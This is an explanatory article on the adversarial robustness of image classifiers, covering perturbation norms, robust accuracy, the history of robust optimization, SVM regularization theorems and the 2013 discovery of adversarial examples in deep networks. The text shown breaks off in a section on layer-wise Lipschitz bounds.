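# Adversarial robustness of deep neural networks: worst-case optimization, small perturbations and the slow rise of robust accuracy

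## Image classifiers, small changes and two kinds of accuracy

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its inputs, chosen to do as much harm as possible. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name what an image shows. For more than a decade, the best image classifiers have been deep neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. These networks make almost no mistakes on several standard collections of images, but a small, carefully computed change to an image is usually enough to make an ordinarily trained network name it wrongly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda image that the network labels as some other animal after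 a change that can be invisible to the human eye.

Researchers did not expect a small change to an image to alter a network's answer, because such a change cannot turn an image of one kind of object into an image of another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the first report of this failure in deep networks, gave that reason. Researchers call a change that causes the failure an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Much of the field's vocabulary is meant to define "small" and "worst-case" precisely.

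### Images, classifiers and training

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide every number by 255 so that the range becomes 0 to 1. If x is the original list and δ (delta) is a list of changes of the same length, the altered image is x + δ, the two lists added entry by entry.

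Four collections of labelled images recur in the literature. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but sorts them into 100 classes. In one of the file formats Krizhevsky distributes, each CIFAR-100 image is stored as two labels followed by 3,072 pixel values. The usual version of ImageNet contains more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

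Most work on robustness has used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench, the public leaderboard where researchers compare their defences, against 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

A classifier for CIFAR-10 is a function that takes 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is its answer. The function's parameters, the adjustable numbers mentioned above, determine the scores it gives a particular image, and are written together as θ (theta). The networks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, all for thumbnail-sized images.

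Setting the parameters requires a measure of how bad an answer is, called the loss. The most common choice is cross-entropy. A fixed formula first converts the ten scores into ten probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the image shows a horse, the loss is zero when the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 1, about 0.11 when it gives 0.9, and about 2.30 when it gives 0.1.

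Suppose now that someone holds the image fixed and raises one parameter by a tiny amount. The loss goes up or down by some multiple of that amount. The list of these multiples, one for each parameter, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and it shows in which direction to move each parameter to make the loss smaller. Training repeats one step many thousands of times: take a batch of labelled images, compute the gradient of their average loss, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. For N training images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the aim is to

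minimize over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ loss(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

A second gradient comes from the same machinery. Hold the parameters fixed, raise one pixel value by a tiny amount, and again the loss moves. Doing this for every pixel value gives 3,072 slopes, the gradient with respect to the input. Where a slope is positive, a brighter value raises the loss; where it is negative, a darker value does. Ordinary training has no need of these slopes, but an attacker does. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, present training and attack as two optimization problems over the same loss. The person training the network keeps the images as they are and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters as they are and adjusts one image to raise it:

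maximize over δ in Δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Here Δ (capital delta) is the perturbation set, the set of changes the adversary may make. The notes conclude from the comparison that a network can reach a very low average loss and still give wrong answers on images close to those it was trained on, because the average over the training images contains no term for an adversary. On this view the vulnerability of ordinary networks is unsurprising, since they were trained only to lower the average loss.

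### How small is small

Without a limit on δ the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the horse with a ship. The limit applies to a norm of δ, a single number that measures the size of a list of changes. Most papers use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm (read "ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For an image with three pixel values and the change (0.03, −0.01, 0.02), the ℓ∞ norm is 0.03 and the ℓ2 norm is √0.0014, or about 0.037.

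The size limit is written ε (epsilon). The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which means each pixel value can change by at most 8 on the original scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, raising some and lowering others.

An ℓ2 limit instead caps the overall size of the change across the image. With the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker could change a single pixel value by about 127 of the 255 steps, or change every value by a little more than 2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, uses both limits for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a tighter ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. These numbers come from earlier work, which aimed for limits small enough that the correct label would stay correct. The norm does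 not guarantee this, so it remains an assumption about images and how people see them.

### Standard and robust accuracy

Standard accuracy, which many papers call "clean accuracy", is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set.

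A made-up test of five images shows how far apart the two can lie.

| Image | Answer on the unmodified image | Answer under the most harmful allowed change | Counts for standard accuracy | Counts for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | frog | frog | yes | yes |
| Ship | ship | airplane | yes | no |
| Truck | truck | truck | yes | yes |
| Cat | cat | dog | yes | no |
| Deer | horse | horse | no | no |

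Standard accuracy is four out of five, or 80%, and robust accuracy is two out of five, or 40%. The deer counts as an error in both. Leaving the image alone is one of the allowed changes, and the classifier labels the unchanged image "horse", so the deer counts as an error in robust accuracy even if some other small change would make the answer "deer". For the same reason, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

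The table requires knowing the most harmful change for each image, which nobody knows in practice. If pixel values move in whole steps, the limit of 8/255 leaves 17 possible values for most of them (up to eight steps up or down, or no change), and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The number of allowed images around a single original therefore has about 3,780 digits. There are better methods than trying them all, but Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and is NP-hard (in a class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method) even when the network has a single layer.

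Researchers therefore run an attack, a procedure that searches for a harmful change, and count the images on which the search fails. If the search in the example above missed the change that turns "ship" into "airplane", the measured robust accuracy would be 60% instead of 40%. The measured value is thus an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack overstates a model's robustness. To make results comparable, RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every model it lists.

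The ordinarily trained network that RobustBench includes for comparison classifies 94.78% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% under attack at 8/255. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports another ordinarily trained network, whose accuracy fell from 74.5% to 0.2% under an ℓ∞ attack of about the same size. The first network's standard accuracy is about 20 points higher, but it is no more robust.

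### Random noise and worst-case noise

Mądry and colleagues point to an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues in which random noise caused a wrong answer only a small fraction of the time, whereas changes computed from the input gradient did so repeatedly. It would therefore be wrong, or at least far too broad, to conclude from these results that neural networks cannot cope with noise.

Testing with random noise estimates the average loss over a set of allowed changes, while an adversary looks for the maximum loss over the same set. To estimate the average, a tester draws many changes δ at random, computes the loss at x + δ for each, and takes the mean. The maximum can be far higher than the average when harmful changes are rare. Suppose one allowed change in a million makes the classifier mislabel an image. A tester who draws a thousand changes at random will miss all the harmful ones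 about 999 times in 1,000 and report that the classifier is stable on that image. By definition, robust accuracy still counts the image as an error. An attacker with access to the gradient can use it to move directly toward changes with high loss.

RobustBench ranks models separately on adversarial perturbations and on common corruptions, which imitate unintentional changes to images. Many of these corruptions are easy to see, unlike most adversarial perturbations. Croce and colleagues score a model on them by its accuracy averaged over the types and severities of corruption. A high score helps predict how the model will handle bad weather or a poor camera, but it is little help in predicting how the model will perform when someone uses a computer to search for a change that fools it.

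### What the attacker has access to

How well an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and every parameter, and can compute the gradient with respect to the input for any image. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the scores, or sometimes just the final answer. The attacker may try random changes to an image and keep each one that lowers the score of the correct class. They can also train a separate network, compute adversarial examples against it, and submit those to the target. This works surprisingly often. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that adversarial examples made for one network also tend to mislead others.

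Researchers normally assume white-box access when they measure robust accuracy. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret faces a less well-informed attacker, but robust accuracy depends on whether a harmful change exists, and secrecy doesn't remove any of those changes. AutoAttack includes one black-box attack alongside its three white-box ones because some models have misleading gradients, and an attack that ignores gradients can succeed where the others fail.

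Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking to withstand such attacks. It classifies 93.68% of the unmodified test images correctly, and 73.71% under the worst changes of at most 8/255 that anyone has found. This gap of twenty points remains after more than a decade of work, even though the images are only 32 × 32 pixels and the best ordinary networks classify them almost perfectly.

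## Worst-case optimization and classifiers before deep learning

An attacker who searches a fixed set for the most harmful change to an image is solving a kind of problem that mathematicians had studied for decades before anyone attacked a deep network. Their field, robust optimization, studies how to make decisions without knowing all the relevant data exactly. The decision-maker specifies the set of values the data could take, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the decision that gives the best result under the worst data in that set. The perturbation set Δ is an uncertainty set in which the uncertain data are pixel values.

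Write v for the decision and d for the data. An ordinary optimization problem uses a single best guess for d and minimizes cost(v, d). The robust version is

minimize over v: max over d in U: cost(v, d)

where U is the uncertainty set. The inner maximum comes after the decision, so whoever picks d may already know v. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, trace problems of this min-max form to the origins of game theory and the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In the same period the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the statistical procedure whose largest expected loss, over all possible states of the world, is smallest.

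### Small errors in a linear program

Much of the early work concerned linear programs, which are problems of finding a list of quantities v that minimizes a weighted sum k·v while keeping other weighted sums within limits, aᵢ·v ≤ tᵢ. (The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products.) The coefficients in aᵢ are often measurements or forecasts, and practitioners usually ignore errors of 0.1% or less.

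Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, shows how small coefficient errors can badly violate a constraint, using an example from PILOT4, a problem in the public NETLIB test collection. The constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387. At the solution found by a leading commercial program, seven terms with coefficients such as −8.598819 add up to about −104,935, and one further term, with a coefficient of exactly 1, adds about 104,958, so the total just meets the requirement. If all seven coefficients are wrong by 0.1% in the unfavourable direction, the sum drops by about 105, or about 450% of the required amount.

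Even random errors can make the solution violate the constraint. When Nemirovski drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%, this happened half the time, and in 18% of the draws the solution fell short by more than 150%. In 13 of the 90 NETLIB problems in an earlier study, errors of only 0.01% were enough to violate some constraint by more than 50%. Random noise seldom fools an image classifier, but an optimal solution to a linear program usually lies on the edge of what the constraints allow, so about half of all random errors push it outside.

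### The robust counterpart

The robust counterpart of a linear program has the same objective, but every constraint must hold for all the data in its uncertainty set:

minimize k·v subject to aᵢ·v ≤ tᵢ for every aᵢ in Uᵢ

Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973) introduced an early version of worst-case optimization, replacing the usual inequalities with the requirement that one set contain another. According to Nemirovski, researchers ignored the idea completely for over two decades and took it up again around 1997.

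An uncertainty set usually has infinitely many members, so the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints. To solve it, one first notes that a·v ≤ t holds for every a in U exactly when the largest value of a·v over U is at most t. Suppose each coefficient aⱼ can lie anywhere within rⱼ of its estimated value āⱼ. The errors are free to vary separately, so the worst error is +rⱼ where vⱼ is positive and −rⱼ where vⱼ is negative. In both cases it adds rⱼ|vⱼ| to the sum, and the whole infinite family shrinks to one constraint:

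ā·v + Σⱼ rⱼ|vⱼ| ≤ t

The drop of 105 in PILOT4 is a sum of this kind. Absolute values are not linear, but an extra variable uⱼ, with −uⱼ ≤ vⱼ ≤ uⱼ, can replace each |vⱼ|. For 30 quantities this takes 61 linear inequalities, compared with up to 2³⁰ (more than a billion) without the extra variables.

For uncertainty sets with other flat-sided shapes, duality does the same work. Let the set consist of all a with Da ≤ d, where D is a matrix and d is now a list of limits. Suppose someone finds a list p of non-negative numbers such that pᵀD = v. Then every a in the set satisfies

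a·v = pᵀDa ≤ p·d

If p·d is at most t, p is a proof that the constraint holds for every a in the set. By linear programming duality, the smallest possible p·d equals the largest possible a·v, so such a p exists whenever the constraint holds throughout the set. A solver can therefore look for v and p together, replacing the condition "for every a" with "for some p". Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) give this derivation in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* and note that the size of the new problem grows only polynomially. Later researchers used dual bounds of the same type to prove that small perturbations cannot change a neural network's answer.

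The method depends on convexity. Each possible a rules out the decisions on one side of a flat boundary. The decisions that remain form a convex set, and efficient algorithms can find the best one in it. The adversary's half of the problem is easy too, because a·v is linear in a, but it can become intractable if a curved function replaces a·v. Nemirovski points out that maximizing a non-negative quadratic function over a box is NP-hard, even if an error of up to 4% is acceptable. An ℓ∞ limit makes the perturbation set a box, and the loss of a deep network is far more complicated than a quadratic.

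### The shape of the uncertainty set

Soyster's model lets every coefficient take its worst value at the same time. This is safe but can be very cautious, and much of the work after 1997 went into finding better sets of possible errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) studied ellipsoids in *Robust Convex Optimization*, which leave out the corners of the box where all the errors are extreme together. They showed in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that a linear program with an ellipsoidal set becomes a conic quadratic program, which computers can also solve efficiently.

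Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim instead limited the number of coefficients that may depart from their estimates. Suppose 100 coefficients in a constraint are uncertain and the decision-maker protects against any Γ (gamma) of them taking their worst values. If the true errors are independent and symmetric, the probability that the solution violates the constraint is at most e^(−Γ²/200). Protecting against any 30 keeps that probability below about 1.1%, and the problem is still a linear program.

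Bertsimas and colleagues give a general rule that limiting the errors to size r in a given norm adds r times the dual norm of v to the constraint. The dual norm of v is the largest value of a·v over all lists a whose original norm is at most 1.

| Limit on the errors | Term added to the constraint | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| No single error exceeds r (ℓ∞) | r‖v‖₁, with ‖v‖₁ the sum of the absolute values | Linear program |
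| The Euclidean length is at most r (ℓ2) | r‖v‖₂, with ‖v‖₂ the Euclidean length | Second-order cone program (another name for a conic quadratic program) |
| The absolute errors add up to at most r (ℓ1) | r‖v‖∞, with ‖v‖∞ the largest absolute value | Linear program |

This kind of protection makes a solution less optimal, but the loss can be small. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) found that robust solutions of the 90 NETLIB problems were almost as good as the ordinary optimal ones. Nemirovski's lectures include a less favourable case, an antenna of ten elements that should send most of its energy upward. The ordinary optimal design sends 85% of the energy in the intended directions if its ten settings are perfect, but only about 15% on average when the settings are off by up to 1%. A robust design for errors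 of that size keeps the average at 72%. Its distance from the target pattern is guaranteed to be at most 0.0815, compared with 0.0589 for the ordinary design with perfect settings.

### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

The same calculation gives the exact effect of an adversarial perturbation on a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each entry of the input x by a weight, adds a constant b, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x + b. If y is the correct label, also +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right. An attacker who may change each entry by at most ε wants to make the margin as small as possible:

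min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: y(w·δ)

Each entry δⱼ contributes ywⱼδⱼ to the last term. The lowest value this can reach is −ε|wⱼ|, when δⱼ has size ε and the opposite sign to ywⱼ. Adding up the entries gives

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

If w = (3, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 1) and y = +1, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2 and ‖w‖₁ is 3 + 1 = 4. Each increase of 0.1 in ε therefore reduces the worst-case margin by 0.4.

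| ε | Most harmful change δ | Altered input x + δ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 0.4 | (−0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 1.4) | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| 0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 1.6) | −0.4 |

No allowed change can alter the classifier's answer when ε is below 0.5, and at least one always can when ε is above it. The formula therefore gives both the best possible attack and a proof of robustness, and nobody has such a formula for deep networks. Random changes rarely find the error, though. At ε = 0.6, a change drawn uniformly from the allowed square causes one less than 2% of the time.

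Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker moves x straight toward the boundary, and the margin falls by ε‖w‖₂. Here ‖w‖₂ is √10, or about 3.16, so the predicted class changes once ε exceeds about 0.63. Under either limit, an attack of a given size reduces the margin less when the classifier has smaller weights.

### Support vector machines as robust classifiers

Statisticians already had a reason to prefer small weights, because a model that fits its training data too closely often does badly on new data. A common remedy, called regularization, adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, connected this remedy to robust optimization. They minimized the worst-case error of a least-squares fit when the data are unknown but bounded, and showed that this amounts to Tikhonov regularization,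 a standard penalty on the squared size of the solution. In an October 2002 workshop talk, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, El Ghaoui presented links between robust linear programming and support vector machines, which were among the most successful classifiers of the time.

A linear support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). An example with a margin of 1 or more has zero loss, and below 1 the loss grows in step with the shortfall. Training minimizes the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this is exactly a robust optimization problem. For m training examples and a number c, the following two problems have the same solutions:

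minimize over w, b: max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c: Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

minimize over w, b: c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The star marks the dual norm. In the first problem there is no penalty, but an adversary may disturb the training examples. In the second there is a penalty but no adversary. (The usual support vector machine penalizes the squared norm, which gives the same classifiers for a suitably adjusted c.)

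The theorem assumes that the adversary has one budget c for the whole training set, so a large disturbance of one example leaves less for the others. It also assumes that the data is non-separable, which means that every choice of w and b misclassifies at least one training example.

The proof compares the two objectives for a fixed w and b. Perturbing example i lowers its margin by at most ‖w‖*‖δᵢ‖, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. The total increase over all examples is therefore at most c‖w‖*. The adversary can reach this bound by using the entire budget on one misclassified example. That example's margin is below zero, so its hinge loss is already positive and rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. The worst-case loss is therefore exactly the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖*, whatever w and b are.

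The second condition matters because the hinge loss has a flat part. With weights (3, −1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an adversary can lower one margin by 0.4. This raises the loss from 1.5 to 1.9 if the margin was −0.5, but the loss stays at zero if the margin was 2. On separable data, an adversary may have to use some of the budget before any loss appears, and Xu and colleagues note that the penalty is then only an upper bound on the increase in loss. Some common versions of the support vector machine first map the data into a space where it is always separable, so only the bound holds for them.

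Earlier work on robust classification had given each example its own disturbance set, independent of the rest. In that case the penalty moves inside each term of the sum:

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖*)

Xu and colleagues considered this too conservative, because it protects against worst-case disturbances of many examples at once. Suppose the disturbances to m examples have a total size of at most c. Any one example could receive all of it, so a set that limits each example independently must allow each a disturbance of size c. The total can then reach mc, and the resulting penalty can be m times as large. Faulty sensors and rounding errors do not produce the worst disturbances for a particular classifier across a thousand examples at once. They cite experiments in which an ordinary regularized classifier often did better under such non-adversarial noise than one built for independent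 worst cases.

That objection is much weaker when someone attacks a finished classifier, because the attacker can compute a separate perturbation of full size ε for every image, and robust accuracy is measured image by image. If the total budget on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 is just enough to move one image by ε, the average image can move by only ε/50,000. The theorem therefore does not show that an ordinary support vector machine has high robust accuracy. Adversarial training of deep networks returned to perturbing each example independently.

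Xu and colleagues mainly wanted the theorem to explain why regularized classifiers do well on new data. They treated test examples as disturbed copies of training examples, and paired each one, where possible, with a training example of the same label within a small distance. As the two sets grow, the share of examples that can be paired approaches 100%, and the regularization penalty accounts for the small distances within the pairs. They used this to prove, without the usual measures of classifier complexity, that support vector machines approach the best achievable error.

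The argument holds in the limit of unlimited data. The proof divides the input space into small cells and needs more examples than there are cells. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, the number of cells has over 6,000 digits if points in the same cell can be no more than 0.5 apart. The result is a reason to expect robustness and good performance on new data to go together for simple classifiers in few dimensions, but it gives no useful guarantee for CIFAR-10.

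### Other meanings of "robust"

Robustness has several technical meanings, and results about one seldom carry over to another. Robust statistics concerns estimates that remain reliable when the assumed statistical model is slightly wrong, for example because a few measurements are corrupt. One of its tools, the influence function, measures how much an estimate moves when an infinitesimal share of the data comes from another source. A training method has algorithmic stability if deleting one training example hardly changes the classifier it produces. Support vector machines do well by both standards, but neither standard concerns changes to the images given to the finished classifier. Xu and colleagues add that these notions are used to analyse a given algorithm, whereas robust optimization is used to construct a new one.

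In distributionally robust optimization, which is closer to the subject of adversarial examples, the adversary chooses a probability distribution for the data instead of individual values. Chen and Paschalidis write the problem as

minimize over θ: sup over Q in Ω: expected loss under Q

where Ω (omega) is a set of distributions and "sup" is, in effect, the maximum. A common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training data, and the kind of distance matters a great deal. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the adversary can give some training examples more weight and others less, but cannot create an image that was not in the training set. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, so it does allow altered images. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, cite several papers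 that treat adversarial robustness as a special case of this distributional kind.

*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) introduced an early distributionally robust classifier. It assumes only that the mean and covariance of each class are known, and minimizes the largest probability of error over all distributions with those means and covariances. This protects against wrong assumptions about the distribution of future examples, which is a different threat from an adversary who alters a particular example after seeing the classifier.

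### Evading spam filters

Spam filters faced adversaries for years before deep learning. A spammer can reword a message until the filter accepts it, and each message that gets through this way is what would now be called an adversarial example. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues modeled this as a game in which each change to a message has a cost for the spammer. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost way past the filter, and the filter's designer takes the spammer's best response into account.

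In 2006, Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis proposed a method for training classifiers against an adversary who deletes features, such as words in an email. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) describes an adversary who may delete up to a fixed number of features and picks those that contribute most to the correct answer. Training against this adversary spreads the weights more evenly. For the input (1, 1), the weights (3, −1) and (1, 1) both give a margin of 2. If the adversary deletes the most useful feature, the margin falls to −1 with the uneven weights and to 1 with the even ones.

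The dual norm explains when even weights are the right defence. If the ℓ1 norm of an attacker's changes is at most ε, the margin can fall by at most ε‖w‖∞, because the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest weight. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used the theorem of Xu and colleagues to match the penalty to the attack in this way. They trained support vector machines with five different penalties to detect spam and malicious PDF files, then let an attacker with full knowledge of each classifier modify a growing number of features. In the PDF test the attacker could only add keywords, since removing one might break the file.

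The classifier with a penalty on ‖w‖∞ was the most robust in both tests, as the theory predicts for an attacker who changes few features. But it gives almost every feature some weight, so it runs more slowly than a classifier that ignores most of them. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ penalties, which produced a classifier that was somewhat less secure but had far fewer non-zero weights.

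These attackers have to keep a spam message readable or a malicious file working, but they don't mind if a person notices the changes, such as odd wording in an email. Researchers on image classifiers later borrowed the mathematics of limited changes but usually chose ε so that the change would be hard to see.

The attack takes a single step against a linear classifier, because the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector w everywhere. When the decision boundary is curved, the gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker has to follow it in small steps and recompute it each time. Battista Biggio and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2013 and used it on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. They attacked support vector machines, some with curved boundaries, and small neural networks.

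## Adversarial perturbations and their discovery in deep networks

While Biggio and colleagues were attacking support vector machines and small networks, Christian Szegedy and six co-authors found the same weakness in networks that classified photographs. They posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on 21 December 2013, some months after Biggio's paper appeared. Ian Goodfellow, one of the six, coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) treats the two discoveries as concurrent, and the earliest record he has of Szegedy's is an e-mail from 2012. He suggests that few people had looked earlier because, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that hardly anyone was interested in contrived ones. In 2024 the machine-learning conference ICLR named *Intriguing properties of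 neural networks* runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

### The smoothness assumption

Deep networks can correctly label a picture whose pixel values are far from those of anything in the training set, such as a picture of a familiar object from a new viewpoint. One explanation was that many layers let a network generalize beyond the neighbourhood of its training examples. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that this explanation took for granted an easier kind of generalization, to images very close to the examples. It assumed that, for a small enough ε, the network gives a high probability of the correct class to every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε, where x is a training image and r is a change to it. Many older methods rely on the same assumption, including support vector machines with curved boundaries.

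Anyone who tested this by adding random noise would have found it confirmed. Szegedy and colleagues ran a search for counterexamples instead.

### Finding the smallest change

For an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l picked in advance, they posed the problem

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r in [0, 1]ᵐ

where f is the classifier. The second condition keeps every pixel value in the legal range, so that x + r is still an image. Instead of a fixed limit ε, this problem has a fixed wrong answer, and the search is for the shortest change that produces it. One kind of result converts into the other. If the shortest successful change to an image, over all wrong labels, has length 0.7, the image counts towards robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 but not at a limit of 1.

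The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for a computer, because it is either true or false and gives no hint about which pixels to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimize c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r in [0, 1]ᵐ

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. A very large c keeps r near zero, so the network's answer doesn't change, while a very small c changes the answer but makes r longer than necessary. The paper describes its line search over c as a search for the minimum c, although the shortest change should come from the largest c that still produces label l. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states the aim more clearly, as finding the c that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance.

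For each c, the minimization used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients and here keeps pixel values within their limits. This procedure would find the shortest change exactly if the loss were convex. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the changes the procedure finds may be longer than necessary, and the sizes in the paper are upper bounds on the smallest harmful change.

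### What the search found

The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. The networks ranged from small MNIST classifiers to the eight-layer ImageNet classifier AlexNet and to QuocNet, which had about a billion parameters and had learned from some ten million unlabeled YouTube images.

They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σrᵢ²/n), where n is the number of values. For AlexNet, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. The paper prints a random selection of the altered photographs, all of which the network labelled "ostrich".

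On MNIST, average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, or roughly 15 brightness steps, were enough to change the labels predicted by two small networks with test errors of about 1.6%. Accuracy on the distorted images was 0% by construction, since the search continues until the label changes. The distortions were surprisingly small. By comparison, accuracy was still 51% on digits made hardly readable by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white.

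The same experiments showed that the weakness wasn't limited to deep networks, since they included three linear classifiers with increasingly strong penalties on their weights. The distortion needed to fool these classifiers rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, as expected from the worst-case margin formula for smaller weights. But test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%, so a heavy penalty on the weights was a poor way to reduce the weakness.

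### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network had its own random blind spots, in which case images altered to fool one would be harmless to another. They altered MNIST training images to fool each model and gave them to the others. The table shows the share of these images that each model misclassified, for four of their six models. The 100-unit and 200-unit networks each had two hidden layers of that width, and the autoencoder was a network whose first layer had learned to reconstruct images.

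| Images altered to fool | Distortion | Linear, strong penalty | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (unaltered) | 0 | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
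| No model (Gaussian noise) | 0.1 | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The best evidence is in the columns for the 100-unit and 200-unit networks. Neither made any mistakes under noise of size 0.1, but smaller changes computed against a different model caused errors in 6.6% to 20.3% of cases. The column for the linear classifier is weaker evidence, because its error rate of 21.1% on images made for the 100-unit network is no higher than its error rate on unaltered images. The changes made for the linear classifier transferred best, but they were more than twice as large as those made for the 100-unit network.

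All these models had learned from the same images, so the blind spots might have come from that particular sample. To test this, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks on the first half and one on the second. They then altered test images to fool each network. These images had a real but weak effect on networks trained on the other half, causing error rates of 5.1% to 8.2%, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for noise of the same size.

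Transfer became much stronger when the changes were lengthened to a size of 0.1 in the same direction. Error across the two halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. The smallest change that fools a network puts the image only just across that network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further on. Attackers who want transfer therefore do better with changes larger than the minimum. They can also compute a change against several networks at once. In a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues, reproduced in Goodfellow's lecture, images made to fool several substitute models almost always fooled another model.

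### Bounds from one layer to the next

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how far a small change could grow on its way through a network. A layer φₖ has a Lipschitz constant Lₖ if, for all x and r,

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

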